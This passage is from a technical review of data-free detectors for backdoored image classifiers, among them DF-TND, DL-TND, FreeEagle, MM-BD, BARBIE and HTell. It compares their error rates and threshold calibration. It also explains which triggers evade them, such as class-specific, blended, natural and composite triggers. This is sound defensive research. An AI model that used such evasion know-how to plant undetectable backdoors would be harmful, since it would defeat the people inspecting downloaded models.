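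AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC for each network design doesn't show that one threshold will work for all of them. Suppose that in one design the largest logit rises are between 10 and 40 in clean networks and between 300 and 600 in backdoored ones, and that in a second design every rise is ten times as large. The AUROC is 1 for each design, but a threshold of 55, which separates clean from backdoored networks in the first design, flags every clean network in the second.

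Even on the original 170 networks, error rates varied widely despite an AUROC that rounds to 1. With the median as the index and thresholds from 0.54 to 0.896, DL-TND detected at least 76.5% of backdoored networks and cleared at least 82% of clean ones. It may therefore have flagged up to 18% of clean networks at 0.54 and missed up to 23.5% of backdoored ones at 0.896. At 0.7, it flagged 1.2% of clean networks and missed 3.5% of backdoored ones. The automatic rule, using the same kind of similarity scores, flagged 21% and missed 13%.

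For an inspector with one network, the choice of threshold can decide the verdict. If DF-TND raises a logit by 120, the network is classified as backdoored at a threshold of 55 and clean at 400, although Wang and colleagues present both thresholds as suitable. The instructions for their published code don't cover how to calibrate the threshold. The inspector would need clean reference networks to find out whether an increase of 120 is unusual.

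*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which presents a different detector, describes a cleaner way to choose a threshold. An authority keeps a pool of clean and poisoned networks, leaves out the one under inspection, and picks the threshold that gives the highest Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) on the others. On the 170 networks tested in 2020, Youden's J was 95 percentage points for DL-TND with a threshold of 0.7, 66 with the outlier rule, and 20 for Neural Cleanse.

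Reference networks help only if they score like clean versions of the suspect network. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) gives an example from language models, using a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The detector flagged two of six clean models that were trained with a different recipe from the reference models'. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. Six models are too few to establish a false alarm rate, but the example shows that a change in training alone can push clean models over a threshold.

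Xiang and colleagues also object to assuming that the inspector has a clean reference network for the same task, because the inspector could then use that network instead. This objection is strong for a company that wants to check a single download. It is weaker if the reference networks are small or inaccurate, or if one operator calibrates a detector once for thousands of uploads.

An outlier rule would need no reference networks. Wang and colleagues describe the rise in the target class's logit as an evident outlier, but they report results with the MAD rule only for DL-TND. DF-TND's false alarm rate with such a rule is therefore unknown.

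### What ten clean networks can establish

Suppose DF-TND had classified all ten clean networks correctly. Its true false alarm rate p could still be well above zero, because a detector with false alarm rate p clears ten independent clean networks with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

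A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of clean networks would still classify ten out of ten clean networks correctly about once in 18 attempts. If a detector flagged one of the ten, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would rise to 39%. Using more seed images doesn't lower these limits.

The evidence for DL-TND is stronger. One false alarm among 85 clean networks puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at about 5.5%, with 95% confidence, provided the threshold was fixed in advance. Showing a rate below 1% at the same confidence would require testing 299 clean networks with no false alarms, and a rate below 0.1% would require 2,995.

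Wang and colleagues also tested a collection in which backdoors were rarer, with only five among 55 networks, and reported the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged networks that have a backdoor, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The area was 0.97 for DL-TND and 0.96 for DF-TND, compared with about 0.09 for a random ranking. If one clean network ranked just above the lowest-ranked of the five backdoored networks, the area would fall from 1 to about 0.97.

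A backdoor rate of one in 11 is also much higher than the ten in 10,000 in the earlier sharing-site example. In that example, DL-TND at its measured error rates would find about ten backdoored networks and wrongly flag 118 clean ones. With the outlier rule, it would find about nine and wrongly flag roughly 2,100 clean ones.

All these limits assume that the tested networks are a random sample of those the inspector will examine. The 85 clean networks differed only in their design, dataset, training batches, number of iterations and initial weights. The 5.5% limit doesn't apply to a downloaded classifier, which may have a different design and an undocumented training history.

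## Independent tests and backdoors that break the assumptions

Independent tests matter because a downloaded network may differ in many ways from those that Wang and colleagues trained for their own tests. Fu and colleagues ran DF-TND on about 4,700 backdoored networks, compared with ten in the original test. With a single threshold for all networks, it caught 11% of the backdoored ones and flagged 5% of the clean ones, whereas flagging 5% of networks at random would have caught about 5% of the backdoored ones.

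### DF-TND on thousands of networks

Fu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, GoogLeNets on German traffic signs, VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, and small seven-layer networks on handwritten digits. For each combination of backdoor and kind of network, they randomly picked 30% of the backdoored and 30% of the clean networks and chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of those clean ones. They then applied that threshold to the remaining networks, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

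The table gives the share of backdoored networks that DF-TND caught. It flagged between 1% and 5% of clean networks in each case.

| Backdoor | ResNet-50, ImageNet | GoogLeNet, traffic signs | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Seven layers, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-agnostic, patch | 76% | 23% | 0% | 5% |
| Class-agnostic, blended | 32% | 8% | 0% | 23% |
| Class-agnostic, filter | 90% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
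| Class-specific, patch | 18% | 19% | 0% | 4% |
| Class-specific, blended | 23% | 17% | 1% | 9% |
| Class-specific, filter | 38% | 28% | 3% | 3% |

In two further tests, DF-TND caught none of the natural triggers on ResNet-50 and none of the composite triggers on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

The average rate across all these tests, weighted by the number of networks, is about 17%. The overall result of 11% is lower because it uses a single threshold for every design and dataset. The lower figure would apply to an operator who scans all kinds of uploads with one threshold.

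DF-TND did worse than chance on VGG-16. It flagged 2% to 4% of the clean networks but almost none of those with a class-agnostic backdoor, so clean networks had the highest scores.

### How much the test conditions explain

Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.99, while Fu and colleagues reported detection rates at a fixed threshold. The difference in measures can account for only a small part of the gap. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of clean networks and catches a share t of backdoored ones. Every backdoored network it misses then scores below every clean network it flags, so at least 0.05 × (1 − t) of all pairs are in the wrong order:

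$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - 0.05\,(1-t)$$

An AUROC of 0.99 therefore requires t to be at least 80%. The 76% for patches on ResNet-50 is close, but the 23% on GoogLeNet and the 0% on VGG-16 are far below.

Weak backdoors can't explain the gap either. For class-agnostic backdoors, Fu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images, compared with 10% to 12% in the original tests, and the average attack success rates ranged from 97.8% to nearly 100%.

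They found that Neural Cleanse caught 90% of the class-agnostic patch backdoors on VGG-16 without flagging any clean networks. Most of the backdoored networks must therefore have contained an unusually small route to the target class, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts. DF-TND either failed to find the route or found it without producing an unusually large rise in the logits.

Neural Cleanse had the full training set in this comparison and took far longer than DF-TND. Inspecting one VGG-16 took an average of 4,412 seconds with Neural Cleanse and 43 seconds with DF-TND. On GoogLeNet, which had 43 classes to test, Neural Cleanse took about ten hours, compared with under two minutes for DF-TND.

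The existing detectors all did poorly when Fu and colleagues applied a single threshold to the whole collection. Neural Cleanse caught 28% of backdoored networks, and ABS caught 21%. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which disturbs neurons and checks whether accuracy drops sharply, caught 33%. STRIP, which also needs an image with the trigger, caught 14%. FreeEagle, the team's own detector, caught 65%.

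Fu and colleagues state in their appendix that they ran DF-TND using the code released by Wang and colleagues with its default settings. This makes the test reproducible, but the defaults may not suit every architecture, since activations have no common scale. If the default penalty on mask size is too strong for VGG-16, the search may leave the image almost unchanged. Calibrating the threshold afterwards would not help in that case, because the search would not have found the trigger.

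Fu and colleagues were also proposing a rival detector and had less reason to tune DF-TND than its inventors. A fair follow-up would adjust the penalty on the 30% of networks set aside for choosing the threshold, then measure detection on the rest. Without such a test, the results show only how DF-TND performs as downloaded, when calibrated on dozens of reference networks that most inspectors would not have.

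### Shallow networks

Fu and colleagues noticed that DF-TND did better on ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, than on GoogLeNet, which has 22. They conjecture that deeper networks allow the search to reconstruct better input images.

The evidence for this is weak. VGG-16 did worse than the seven-layer network on most backdoors, although it is deeper. Each design in the table also had its own dataset, so depth changed together with the number of classes and the kind of image. Fu and colleagues started their ResNet-50 networks from weights trained on ImageNet, and the features learned there may have improved the reconstructions regardless of depth.

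Small images alone don't seem to prevent DF-TND from working, since Wang and colleagues recovered cross-shaped patterns from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Training shallow and deep networks from scratch on the same poisoned images would test the conjecture directly.

### Backdoors with one source class

The class-specific patch, blended and filter backdoors in the table each had a single source class, so their triggers did not make the network assign images from other classes to the target class. On ResNet-50, restricting a patch backdoor to one source class reduced DF-TND's detection rate from 76% to 18%.

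Fu and colleagues attribute this to DF-TND's reliance on a perturbation that sends any input to the target class, but that describes Neural Cleanse better. DF-TND's search maximises an activation and doesn't require any input to change class.

The cover samples used in training may explain this better, because they limit how strongly the trigger can push towards the target class, whereas a class-agnostic backdoor has no such limit. Suppose the network gives a stop sign a logit of 5 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", and gives a warning sign 9 for "warning" and 0 for "speed limit". A sticker that adds 7 to the speed-limit logit changes the answer for the stop sign but not for the warning sign. If the sticker added 50, the network would classify both as speed limits, and training would penalise the error on the warning sign.

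The network could also learn to react only when the sticker appears with features of a stop sign. Random noise contains no stop sign, so a search from noise would have to produce both the sticker and those features. In either case, DF-TND should find a smaller rise in the target's logit.

Fu and colleagues did not test DL-TND, but its scoring rule suggests a similar weakness. In a ten-class network with one example per class, nine images lie outside the target class, and the backdoor works on only one of them, so it can account for only one high similarity score. The 75th percentile of nine scores is high only if at least three scores are high, and the median only if at least five are. The universal search is also unlikely to find the trigger, because the trigger would change the prediction for only one of the nine images.

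Testing each pair of source and target classes separately might solve this, but an inspector would need at least two images from each class, and probably more. Ten classes would also require 90 tests. With only one image per class, the universal perturbation for a pair would have to work on just that image. It would then be a per-image perturbation, and comparing it with another would not show whether images share a route.

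### Triggers that are not small patches

Both 2020 detectors penalise large masks, so they favour compact triggers. Fu and colleagues' blended trigger covers the whole image at 20% strength. On a 224-by-224 image, its mask entries would add up to about 10,000, as much as those of a solid 100-by-100 square. On ResNet-50, DF-TND caught 32% of the class-agnostic backdoors that used this blended trigger, less than half its rate for patches.

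The number of neurons involved may matter too. Fu and colleagues suggest that a patch affects few neurons in the later layers, so each needs a strong connection to the target class, while a blended pattern can work through many weaker connections. DF-TND favours a single strongly activated neuron, so it should find the patch more easily. But on handwritten digits it detected 23% of the class-agnostic blended backdoors and only 5% of the patches, which doesn't fit this explanation.

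A photo filter is even less like a patch, but DF-TND had its best result on filters, detecting 90% of the class-agnostic ones on ResNet-50. The search can therefore find some triggers that are not small patches.

One possible reason is that this vintage filter alters only the red channel, and does so uniformly across the image. A neuron that detects the resulting tint might also respond to a small, strongly coloured area, which the search could easily produce. The digit images have no colours, so Fu and colleagues used a negative filter on them, which swaps dark and light. DF-TND caught none of those class-agnostic backdoors.

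Natural and composite triggers break two assumptions. To find the meadow trigger, the search would have to reproduce a feature of the background, and that trigger doesn't work on every class. To find a composite trigger, the search would have to combine features of two classes, such as a car and a frog. Neurons that respond to these features would look normal, because clean networks need them too.

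Neural Cleanse also caught none of the natural-trigger or composite networks. ABS caught 31% of the natural-trigger networks, and ANP caught 90% of the composite ones, using clean labelled images. The composite backdoors must therefore have left detectable traces in the neurons, even though neither DF-TND nor Neural Cleanse found them by searching for an input pattern. They were also weaker than the others, with an average success rate of 81%, which may have made them harder for DF-TND to detect.

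### DL-TND as a baseline

DL-TND did much worse in the few independent tests than in the original ones. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, compared it with their own detector, which favours triggers made of few connected pieces. They used the first four rounds of TrojAI, which have 1,000 to 1,104 networks each, plus 200 networks for handwritten digits and 200 for CIFAR-10. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, tested DL-TND on vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and learn how much weight each tile should give to the others. They trained 600 vision transformers for each of two datasets.

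The table shows the AUROC of DL-TND and Neural Cleanse. The two transformer rows come from Lyu and colleagues, and the others from Hu and colleagues.

| Networks | DL-TND | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, round 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI, round 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI, round 3 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| TrojAI, round 4 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
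| Handwritten digits, transformers | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, transformers | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The TrojAI rounds violate several of DL-TND's assumptions. Some of their triggers are polygons that vary in shape, size and colour, and others are one of five photo filters. Hu and colleagues also cite the deeper networks and the variety of objects and backgrounds. Xiang and colleagues found that the scale of the scores differs between designs, which could also lower the AUROC if a round mixes several designs.

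The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues planted square triggers and poisoned 20% of the images, which should suit DL-TND. Yet they obtained an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while Wang and colleagues had reported 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with only one image per class. Neural Cleanse clearly outperformed DL-TND in the new test, although it had done much worse than DL-TND in the original comparison.

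A violated assumption about the trigger can't easily explain that. Hu and colleagues write that they either reran the earlier detectors with the original code or took the figures from related papers, but their main text doesn't specify which they did for DL-TND, so unsuitable settings could be responsible. It's also possible that DL-TND doesn't transfer to networks that Wang and colleagues didn't train, because those networks differ in some way that matters.

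Lyu and colleagues say the detectors score low on transformers because they were designed for convolutional networks. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it if DL-TND also scores 0.52 on Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

The two studies are not fully independent. Chao Chen of Stony Brook University co-wrote both, and each study built networks with code from the US standards institute NIST and proposed a rival detector. Hu and colleagues also trained their detector on labelled clean and backdoored networks, which DL-TND doesn't use. Their detector's AUROC on the fourth round was 0.92 with 800 such networks and 0.77 with 25. An inspector with one network and a few photographs could not use that version, so its success doesn't show that a better method exists for that inspector, although DL-TND's own scores remain poor.

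### Results on small benchmarks

The gap between original and later results extends beyond these two detectors. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs.

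The reviewers then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 16 defences (the count in their abstract; their introduction gives 15) against five attacks, using the MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K datasets and four network designs, one of them a transformer. They found that performance on toy benchmarks did not carry over to realistic ones. On harder datasets and against less conspicuous attacks, the defences did substantially worse than the published claims.

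They also found that most papers test only visible patches and attacks that change the labels, and that papers almost never report computing time or memory. Fu and colleagues' comparison improves on this by including filters and natural triggers and reporting how long each detector took.

The review supports caution about DL-TND and DF-TND only indirectly. It covers papers from nine conferences, plus two popular older defences from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues presented their detectors at the European Conference on Computer Vision, which is not one of the nine. Many of the reviewed defences serve other purposes, such as cleaning training data or removing a backdoor. The reviewers also assume that the defender has a set of clean images.

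Its point about dataset size does apply to both detectors. Wang and colleagues tested them on nine ImageNet classes, and Fu and colleagues tested DF-TND on 20. A classifier for all 1,000 would have many more pairs of similar classes that it could confuse after a small change to the input.

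## Later detectors that examine internal layers without data

A trigger can be a sticker, a photo filter or a scene feature such as a meadow, and a method that searches for triggers in the image has to handle every form. But a trigger of any form works only if it changes the class scores, so it should leave some trace in the layers that compute them. Fu and colleagues therefore designed FreeEagle to cut the network in two and search for artificial inputs to the later part, instead of searching for a trigger in the image.

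Unlike DF-TND, a detector that writes values directly into an internal layer may find abnormal behavior that no image ever causes. It also can't show what the trigger looks like, which matters to a model-sharing site that has to justify banning an uploader.

### FreeEagle step by step

The inspector first chooses where to cut the network. The layers before the cut must be able to recognise a trigger, and those after it must do enough of the processing to show how the network treats the trigger. Fu and colleagues recommend cutting networks of up to 30 layers near the middle (at the 8th layer of VGG-16, for example) and deeper ones near the 10th layer. The part after the cut is therefore much larger than the head.

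For each class c, the inspector starts from random values h at the cut and adjusts them to minimise

$$-\log p_c(h) + \lambda\,\|h\|_2$$

Here p_c is the probability that the later layers give to class c. The first term approaches 0 as p_c approaches 1. The second term, with λ set to 0.005, discourages extreme values. If the layer before the cut never outputs negative numbers, the search doesn't allow them either. For each class, the inspector runs the search twice and averages the results to get one artificial representation, h_c.

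The inspector then feeds each h_c through the later layers and records the probabilities of all the other classes. For an artificial stop sign, the network might assign 1% to "speed limit" and 0.001% to "warning", which are both small but differ by a factor of a thousand.

Fu and colleagues expect such a difference because of how the later layers learn from poisoned data. To fit a stop sign that has a sticker on it and is labelled "speed limit", these layers must let the sticker's features override the stop sign's. This weakens the link between stop-sign features and the stop-sign class, and strengthens the target class. Fu and colleagues argue that some of this bias towards the target class remains when the sticker is absent. The bias doesn't show up reliably on real photographs, which vary in how clearly they display their class, so they use artificial representations optimised until they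 stop improving.

This procedure also covers class-specific backdoors. It tests each class as the possible source, and the recorded probabilities show its effect on every possible target. For ten classes, it checks all 90 source-target pairs with 20 short searches, whereas searching the image for a trigger between each pair would take 90 long ones.

### A score based on quartiles

For each class k, FreeEagle averages the probability it receives from the other classes' representations:

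$$s_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c\neq k} p_k(h_c)$$

where K is the number of classes. It then compares the largest average with the spread of the rest:

$$M = \frac{\max(s) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Here are three invented networks with nine classes, with the averages in thousandths:

| Network | Sorted averages | Q₁ | Q₃ | M |
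|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Strong backdoor | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 14 | 2 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Weak backdoor | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.33 |

The weak backdoor lowers the score because it raises one class from 3 to 6, level with a class that was already high for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The highest class then no longer stands out. Fu and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where a clean VGG-16 scored 0.962, partly because cats and dogs resemble each other. One network with a patch backdoor scored 3.681, and another scored only 0.397.

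They therefore use the distance from a typical clean score, |M − 1.0| for colour images and |M − 1.5| for greyscale ones. The three real networks then score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60, so both backdoored ones rank above the clean one. But M can't fall below 0, so a network with a low M is at most 1.0 from the typical value for colour images. If an inspector sets the threshold above 1.0, FreeEagle will miss all backdoors of the weaker kind.

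The typical clean values of 1.0 and 1.5 come from clean networks. Using quartiles removes differences that multiply every average by the same number, but changing the scale of the logits doesn't multiply them all equally. Doubling the logits roughly squares the small probabilities, so a class that received ten times as much probability as another from the same representation would now receive a hundred times as much. FreeEagle therefore doesn't fully avoid the problem of scale that affects DF-TND.

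The score is also unreliable when there are few classes. With three averages a ≤ b ≤ c and the usual interpolation, the quartiles lie halfway between neighbours, and M simplifies to (c − b)/(c − a). M can never exceed 1, however strong the backdoor, so the three-class road-sign network could never get a high score. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few classes are a weakness and suggest using a score without quartiles for these tasks, such as the largest average minus the smallest.

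### What FreeEagle detected

With a separate threshold for each kind of network and backdoor, FreeEagle detected 73% to 100% of class-agnostic backdoors and 70% to 89% of class-specific ones, while flagging at most 5% of clean networks. It also detected 86% of composite triggers and 62% of natural ones, whereas DF-TND detected none of either.

With a single threshold for the whole collection, FreeEagle caught 65% of backdoored networks and flagged 4% of clean ones. DF-TND caught 11% of backdoored networks. FreeEagle's detection rate was higher in every separate test except the one on natural triggers. A platform that receives every kind of network should expect a rate closer to 65% than to those higher results.

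FreeEagle took 81 seconds on a VGG-16 with ten classes and about 18 minutes on a GoogLeNet with 43. It worked less well on networks trained without data augmentation, which varies the training images by flipping or shifting them. Fu and colleagues argue that skipping augmentation also makes the network and its backdoor less useful.

### The largest margin each class can reach

MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, stays closer to DF-TND. As Yu and colleagues describe it, MM-BD also starts from random noise and follows the gradient, but it looks at the output instead of a neuron. For each class it estimates the largest possible lead over all other classes:

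$$\max_x\Big[f_k(x) - \max_{j\neq k} f_j(x)\Big]$$

If the best image for "stop" gives logits of 20, 8 and 5, the margin for "stop" is 12. A class with an unusually large margin is the suspected target.

This method still assumes that a backdoor allows an abnormally strong response, but it avoids the weakness of relying on one neuron. Its search for the largest margin can favour a trigger that moderately activates many neurons, because the margin reflects their combined effect. However, it needs a separate search for every class.

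A class with a very distinctive feature could also produce a large margin without a backdoor, because the search isn't limited to small or unnatural changes. In tests on CIFAR-10 networks with eight different patch triggers, Yu and colleagues found that MM-BD flagged 88% of backdoored EfficientNets and 15% of clean ones. On GoogLeNets, it flagged 6% of the backdoored networks and 50% of the clean ones.

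### A contest between two representations

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, replaced high activations with a contest. They take a representation of class b and gradually mix in one of class k until the network's answer changes to k. The share of k needed is the relative competition score:

$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k} = \min\beta \quad\text{such that}\quad (1-\beta)\,h_b + \beta\,h_k \text{ is classified as } k$$

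Suppose the rest of the network is a single linear layer, b leads k by 4 on the first representation, and k leads b by 4 on the second. Then k's lead in the mixture is 8β − 4, and the answer changes at β = 0.5. If h_b instead comes from an image with a trigger and b leads by 12 on it, k's lead is 16β − 12, and the answer changes only at β = 0.75, so the mixture needs a larger share of the second representation to change the answer.

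Zhang and colleagues first checked this on five VGG-16 networks, using real images, plus images with the trigger for the backdoored networks. The clean network had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44 for the two classes of interest. A class-agnostic backdoor raised the target class's average to 0.65. A class-specific one lowered the *source* class's average to 0.32, because the trigger easily displaces that class. A backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image lowered the target class's average to 0.17. Backdoors can therefore raise or lower the score, so an inspector has to know the normal range.

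An inspector who has no images computes the scores from representations found by optimisation, much as in FreeEagle. BARBIE finds two sets of these representations, one meant to resemble ordinary representations and the other to exaggerate any abnormal ones. It then derives several indicators from the scores and checks whether they fall within the range for clean networks.

Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 networks with 14 kinds of attack. They report average true positive rates 17% higher than earlier detectors' for class-agnostic backdoors, 28% higher for class-specific ones and 43% higher for triggers that vary between images. BARBIE needs no images, but its normal range depends on clean networks, even though the paper describes an inspector who has only the suspect network.

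### Why a backdoor may change the last layer

Two detectors published in May 2026 go all the way to the end of the network and run no search. The reason to look there comes from the training rule. If the last layer computes logits from a representation h, one training step on a doctored image changes the target class's weights w_t by

$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(1 - p_t)\,h$$

where η is the step size and p_t the probability the network currently gives to the target. Suppose the sticker activates the third of three neurons, so that h is (0, 0, 4), and p_t is 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the third weight rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36. Thousands of doctored images repeat the push until the network reliably gives them the target label.

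Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, use this argument for DFBScanner, which reads the last layer's weights and constants without running the network. They found that the mark varies between networks. The target's average weight rose in some, its constant rose instead in a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, and only the shape of the weight distribution changed in others. DFBScanner therefore combines several measures and compares them with those of clean networks. In a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, it caught 97.17% and flagged 0.95% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network.

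### Random vectors in the head

HTell, from a partly overlapping team, tests what the head does instead of reading its weights. It generates random vectors of the right length, feeds them straight into the head and averages the probability each class receives:

$$r_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_k(h_n)$$

If the largest r_k exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the network and names class k as the target. In one test with ten classes, where equal shares would be 0.1 each, the threshold was 0.179. Yu and colleagues reason that a backdoor enlarges the target's region in the space of representations, so random vectors land in it more often.

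A single-layer head makes the link to the weights explicit. If each entry of the vector is a random number between 0 and 1, its average is ½, and the average logit of class k is

$$b_k + \tfrac12\sum_j w_{kj}$$

with b_k the constant. Raising each of 512 weights by only 0.01 adds 2.56 to this average and multiplies the odds against an otherwise equal class by 13. With ten equal classes, the favoured one would rise from 10% to about 59%. HTell thus responds to many small changes that would be hard to see one by one, and to a change in the constant as well.

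Some network designs produce both positive and negative values before the head. For most of these, HTell draws vectors centred on 0, so the average logit depends only on the constant. The weights still matter, because larger weights make a class's logit vary more in both directions, so it is the highest more often. HTell chooses between the two kinds of vector by passing 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers and checking the range of the resulting values.

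The better kind of vector depends on the network architecture. On EfficientNets, vectors centred on 0 caught 96.8% of backdoored networks with no false alarms, while the other kind caught 62.5% with 10% false alarms. On ResNet-18, the other kind did better.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of over 6,000 backdoored and over 700 clean networks, covering 14 designs and 21 attacks. In the main part of the benchmark, HTell missed 47 of 4,850 backdoored networks and flagged nine of 426 clean ones, which gives the reported rates of 99.03% true positives and 2.11% false positives. The average inspection took 12.69 milliseconds on a graphics card. On a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, it took 83 milliseconds per inspection on a smaller selection of networks.

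HTell did nearly as well in the other tests. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, it caught 43 of 48 backdoors. All-to-all backdoors have no single target class, so Yu and colleagues used a variant that compares a network's whole set of averages with those of clean networks. The variant caught 693 of 700 backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean networks.

The benchmark covers more kinds of attack than most of the tests that Abad and colleagues reviewed, but its images are still small, and none of its datasets has more than 200 classes.

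HTell also needs more than a suspect network, because its developers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the kind of vector, the statistic and the threshold for each design. They concede that making these choices is difficult for a new design. An operator with many uploads may not need a threshold, because it can rank the networks by HTell's score. When the developers ranked collections of CIFAR-10 networks this way, the average precision was above 91% for each of four designs, even when half the networks were backdoored.

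### The detectors on the same networks

Yu and colleagues also ran the earlier detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks from their benchmark, with thresholds tuned separately for each dataset and design. DQ, an older method in the table, looks only for the class with the highest average weight in the last layer.

| Detector | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks flagged | Average time |
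|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 7% | 9% | 2.5 hours |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35% | 19% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours |
| DQ | 58% | 16% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| HTell | 99% | 2% | 12 milliseconds |

BARBIE's high detection rate means little because it also flags most clean networks. Yu and colleagues suspect that its measure is unstable across clean networks trained from scratch with different random starting points. DQ did better than FreeEagle and MM-BD with almost no computation, which supports the idea that many ordinary backdoors leave detectable traces in the last layer.

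Yu and colleagues' figures for DF-TND are doubtful. They say they shortened its search on the larger datasets by examining only the presumed target class, but the objective in the published search doesn't involve a class. The average time they report also rose from 92 seconds with ten classes to 990 seconds with 43, on the same seven designs. They may have run a per-class version rather than the detector Wang and colleagues described.

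FreeEagle's 35% is also well below the 65% its developers measured, even though separate thresholds should have helped it. The new benchmark has more kinds of attack and more designs, and whoever runs FreeEagle has to choose its cutting point for each design. It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a real weakness and how much from settings its developers would have chosen differently.

Several times now, a team has reported strong results for its own detector and found that earlier detectors do much worse on new networks. DF-TND did badly in the tests for FreeEagle, and FreeEagle and BARBIE then did badly in the tests for HTell. HTell's 99% deserves some caution until someone else measures it.

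### Classifiers trained on weights

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, using each weight as a separate input. The method requires neither images nor running the network being tested.

They first tested a simpler idea, that a backdoored network's weights might be larger overall because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. In one TrojAI round, backdoored and clean networks overlapped so much that the average size of the weights distinguished them no better than chance. But a classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time.

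The full method has four main steps:

1. If all the networks started from the same published network, subtract its weights, which leaves only what later training changed.
2. Divide each layer's values by their standard deviation.
3. Keep the 25 layers that best separate the two groups, and within them the 1,000 best individual weights.
4. Train a logistic regression, which adds up the chosen weights with learned coefficients and turns the total into a probability.

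The third step scores each weight by how far its AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, because a weight that is usually lower in backdoored networks is as informative as one that is usually higher.

With so many weights and so few networks, some weights will separate clean from backdoored networks by chance. Given 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks with 25 million weights each, the best thousand weights would all have an AUROC above 0.8 or below 0.2 even if no weight had anything to do with the backdoor. Only results on other networks can show that the separation is real, so Huster and colleagues tune the classifier on held-out networks and use the competitions' separate test sets. They report that clean and backdoored networks are linearly separable in the large majority of the problems they examined.

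The neurons in a layer can change places without affecting the output, so when networks are trained from scratch, the 17th neuron of one does not correspond to the 17th of another. Sorting the values within each layer removes this arbitrary order. Without sorting, the classifier sometimes did hardly better than chance on such networks. On networks adapted from a common starting point, sorting made it slightly worse, presumably because their neurons still corresponded and sorting discarded that information.

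The method needs networks of the same design as the suspect one, and the TrojAI rounds used for it supply between 120 and 288 labelled networks each. That is fewer than the thousands used by universal litmus patterns or MNTD, and comparable with the 570 used by HTell. But HTell uses its networks only to set a few options and a threshold, while the linear classifier learns a thousand coefficients from its training networks, so it is more likely to learn patterns specific to one attacker or training procedure. In a competition, the test networks come from the same source as the training networks, unlike an unfamiliar network that someone has uploaded.

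### Pre-trained networks

The clean networks in HTell's benchmark started from random weights. Many developers instead start with a pre-trained network, one already trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to their own task.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026) tests data-free detectors on pre-trained networks. Its researchers describe it as the first large-scale study of the question. The benchmark has more than 30,000 networks and covers common backdoor attacks. Existing data-free detectors failed on most of the pre-trained networks. The researchers improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

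This is the most important evidence against the high detection rates above, because it concerns the networks people are likely to download. It may not apply equally to every detector. HTell and DFBScanner came out only three months before the study, probably too late to be included. The ResNet-50 networks of Fu and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, yet FreeEagle caught 73% to 99% of those with patch, blended or filter backdoors. That result covers only one network design on one dataset, with thresholds set on networks of the same kind.

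Pre-training could interfere with detection in at least two ways. A pre-trained network already has useful features and needs only small changes to learn a new task and a backdoor, so the backdoor may distort the later layers less. Clean pre-trained networks may also differ from clean networks trained from scratch, because they inherit peculiarities of the original training. A normal range measured on networks trained from scratch would then be wrong for them. Comparing the two kinds of clean network would test the second explanation.

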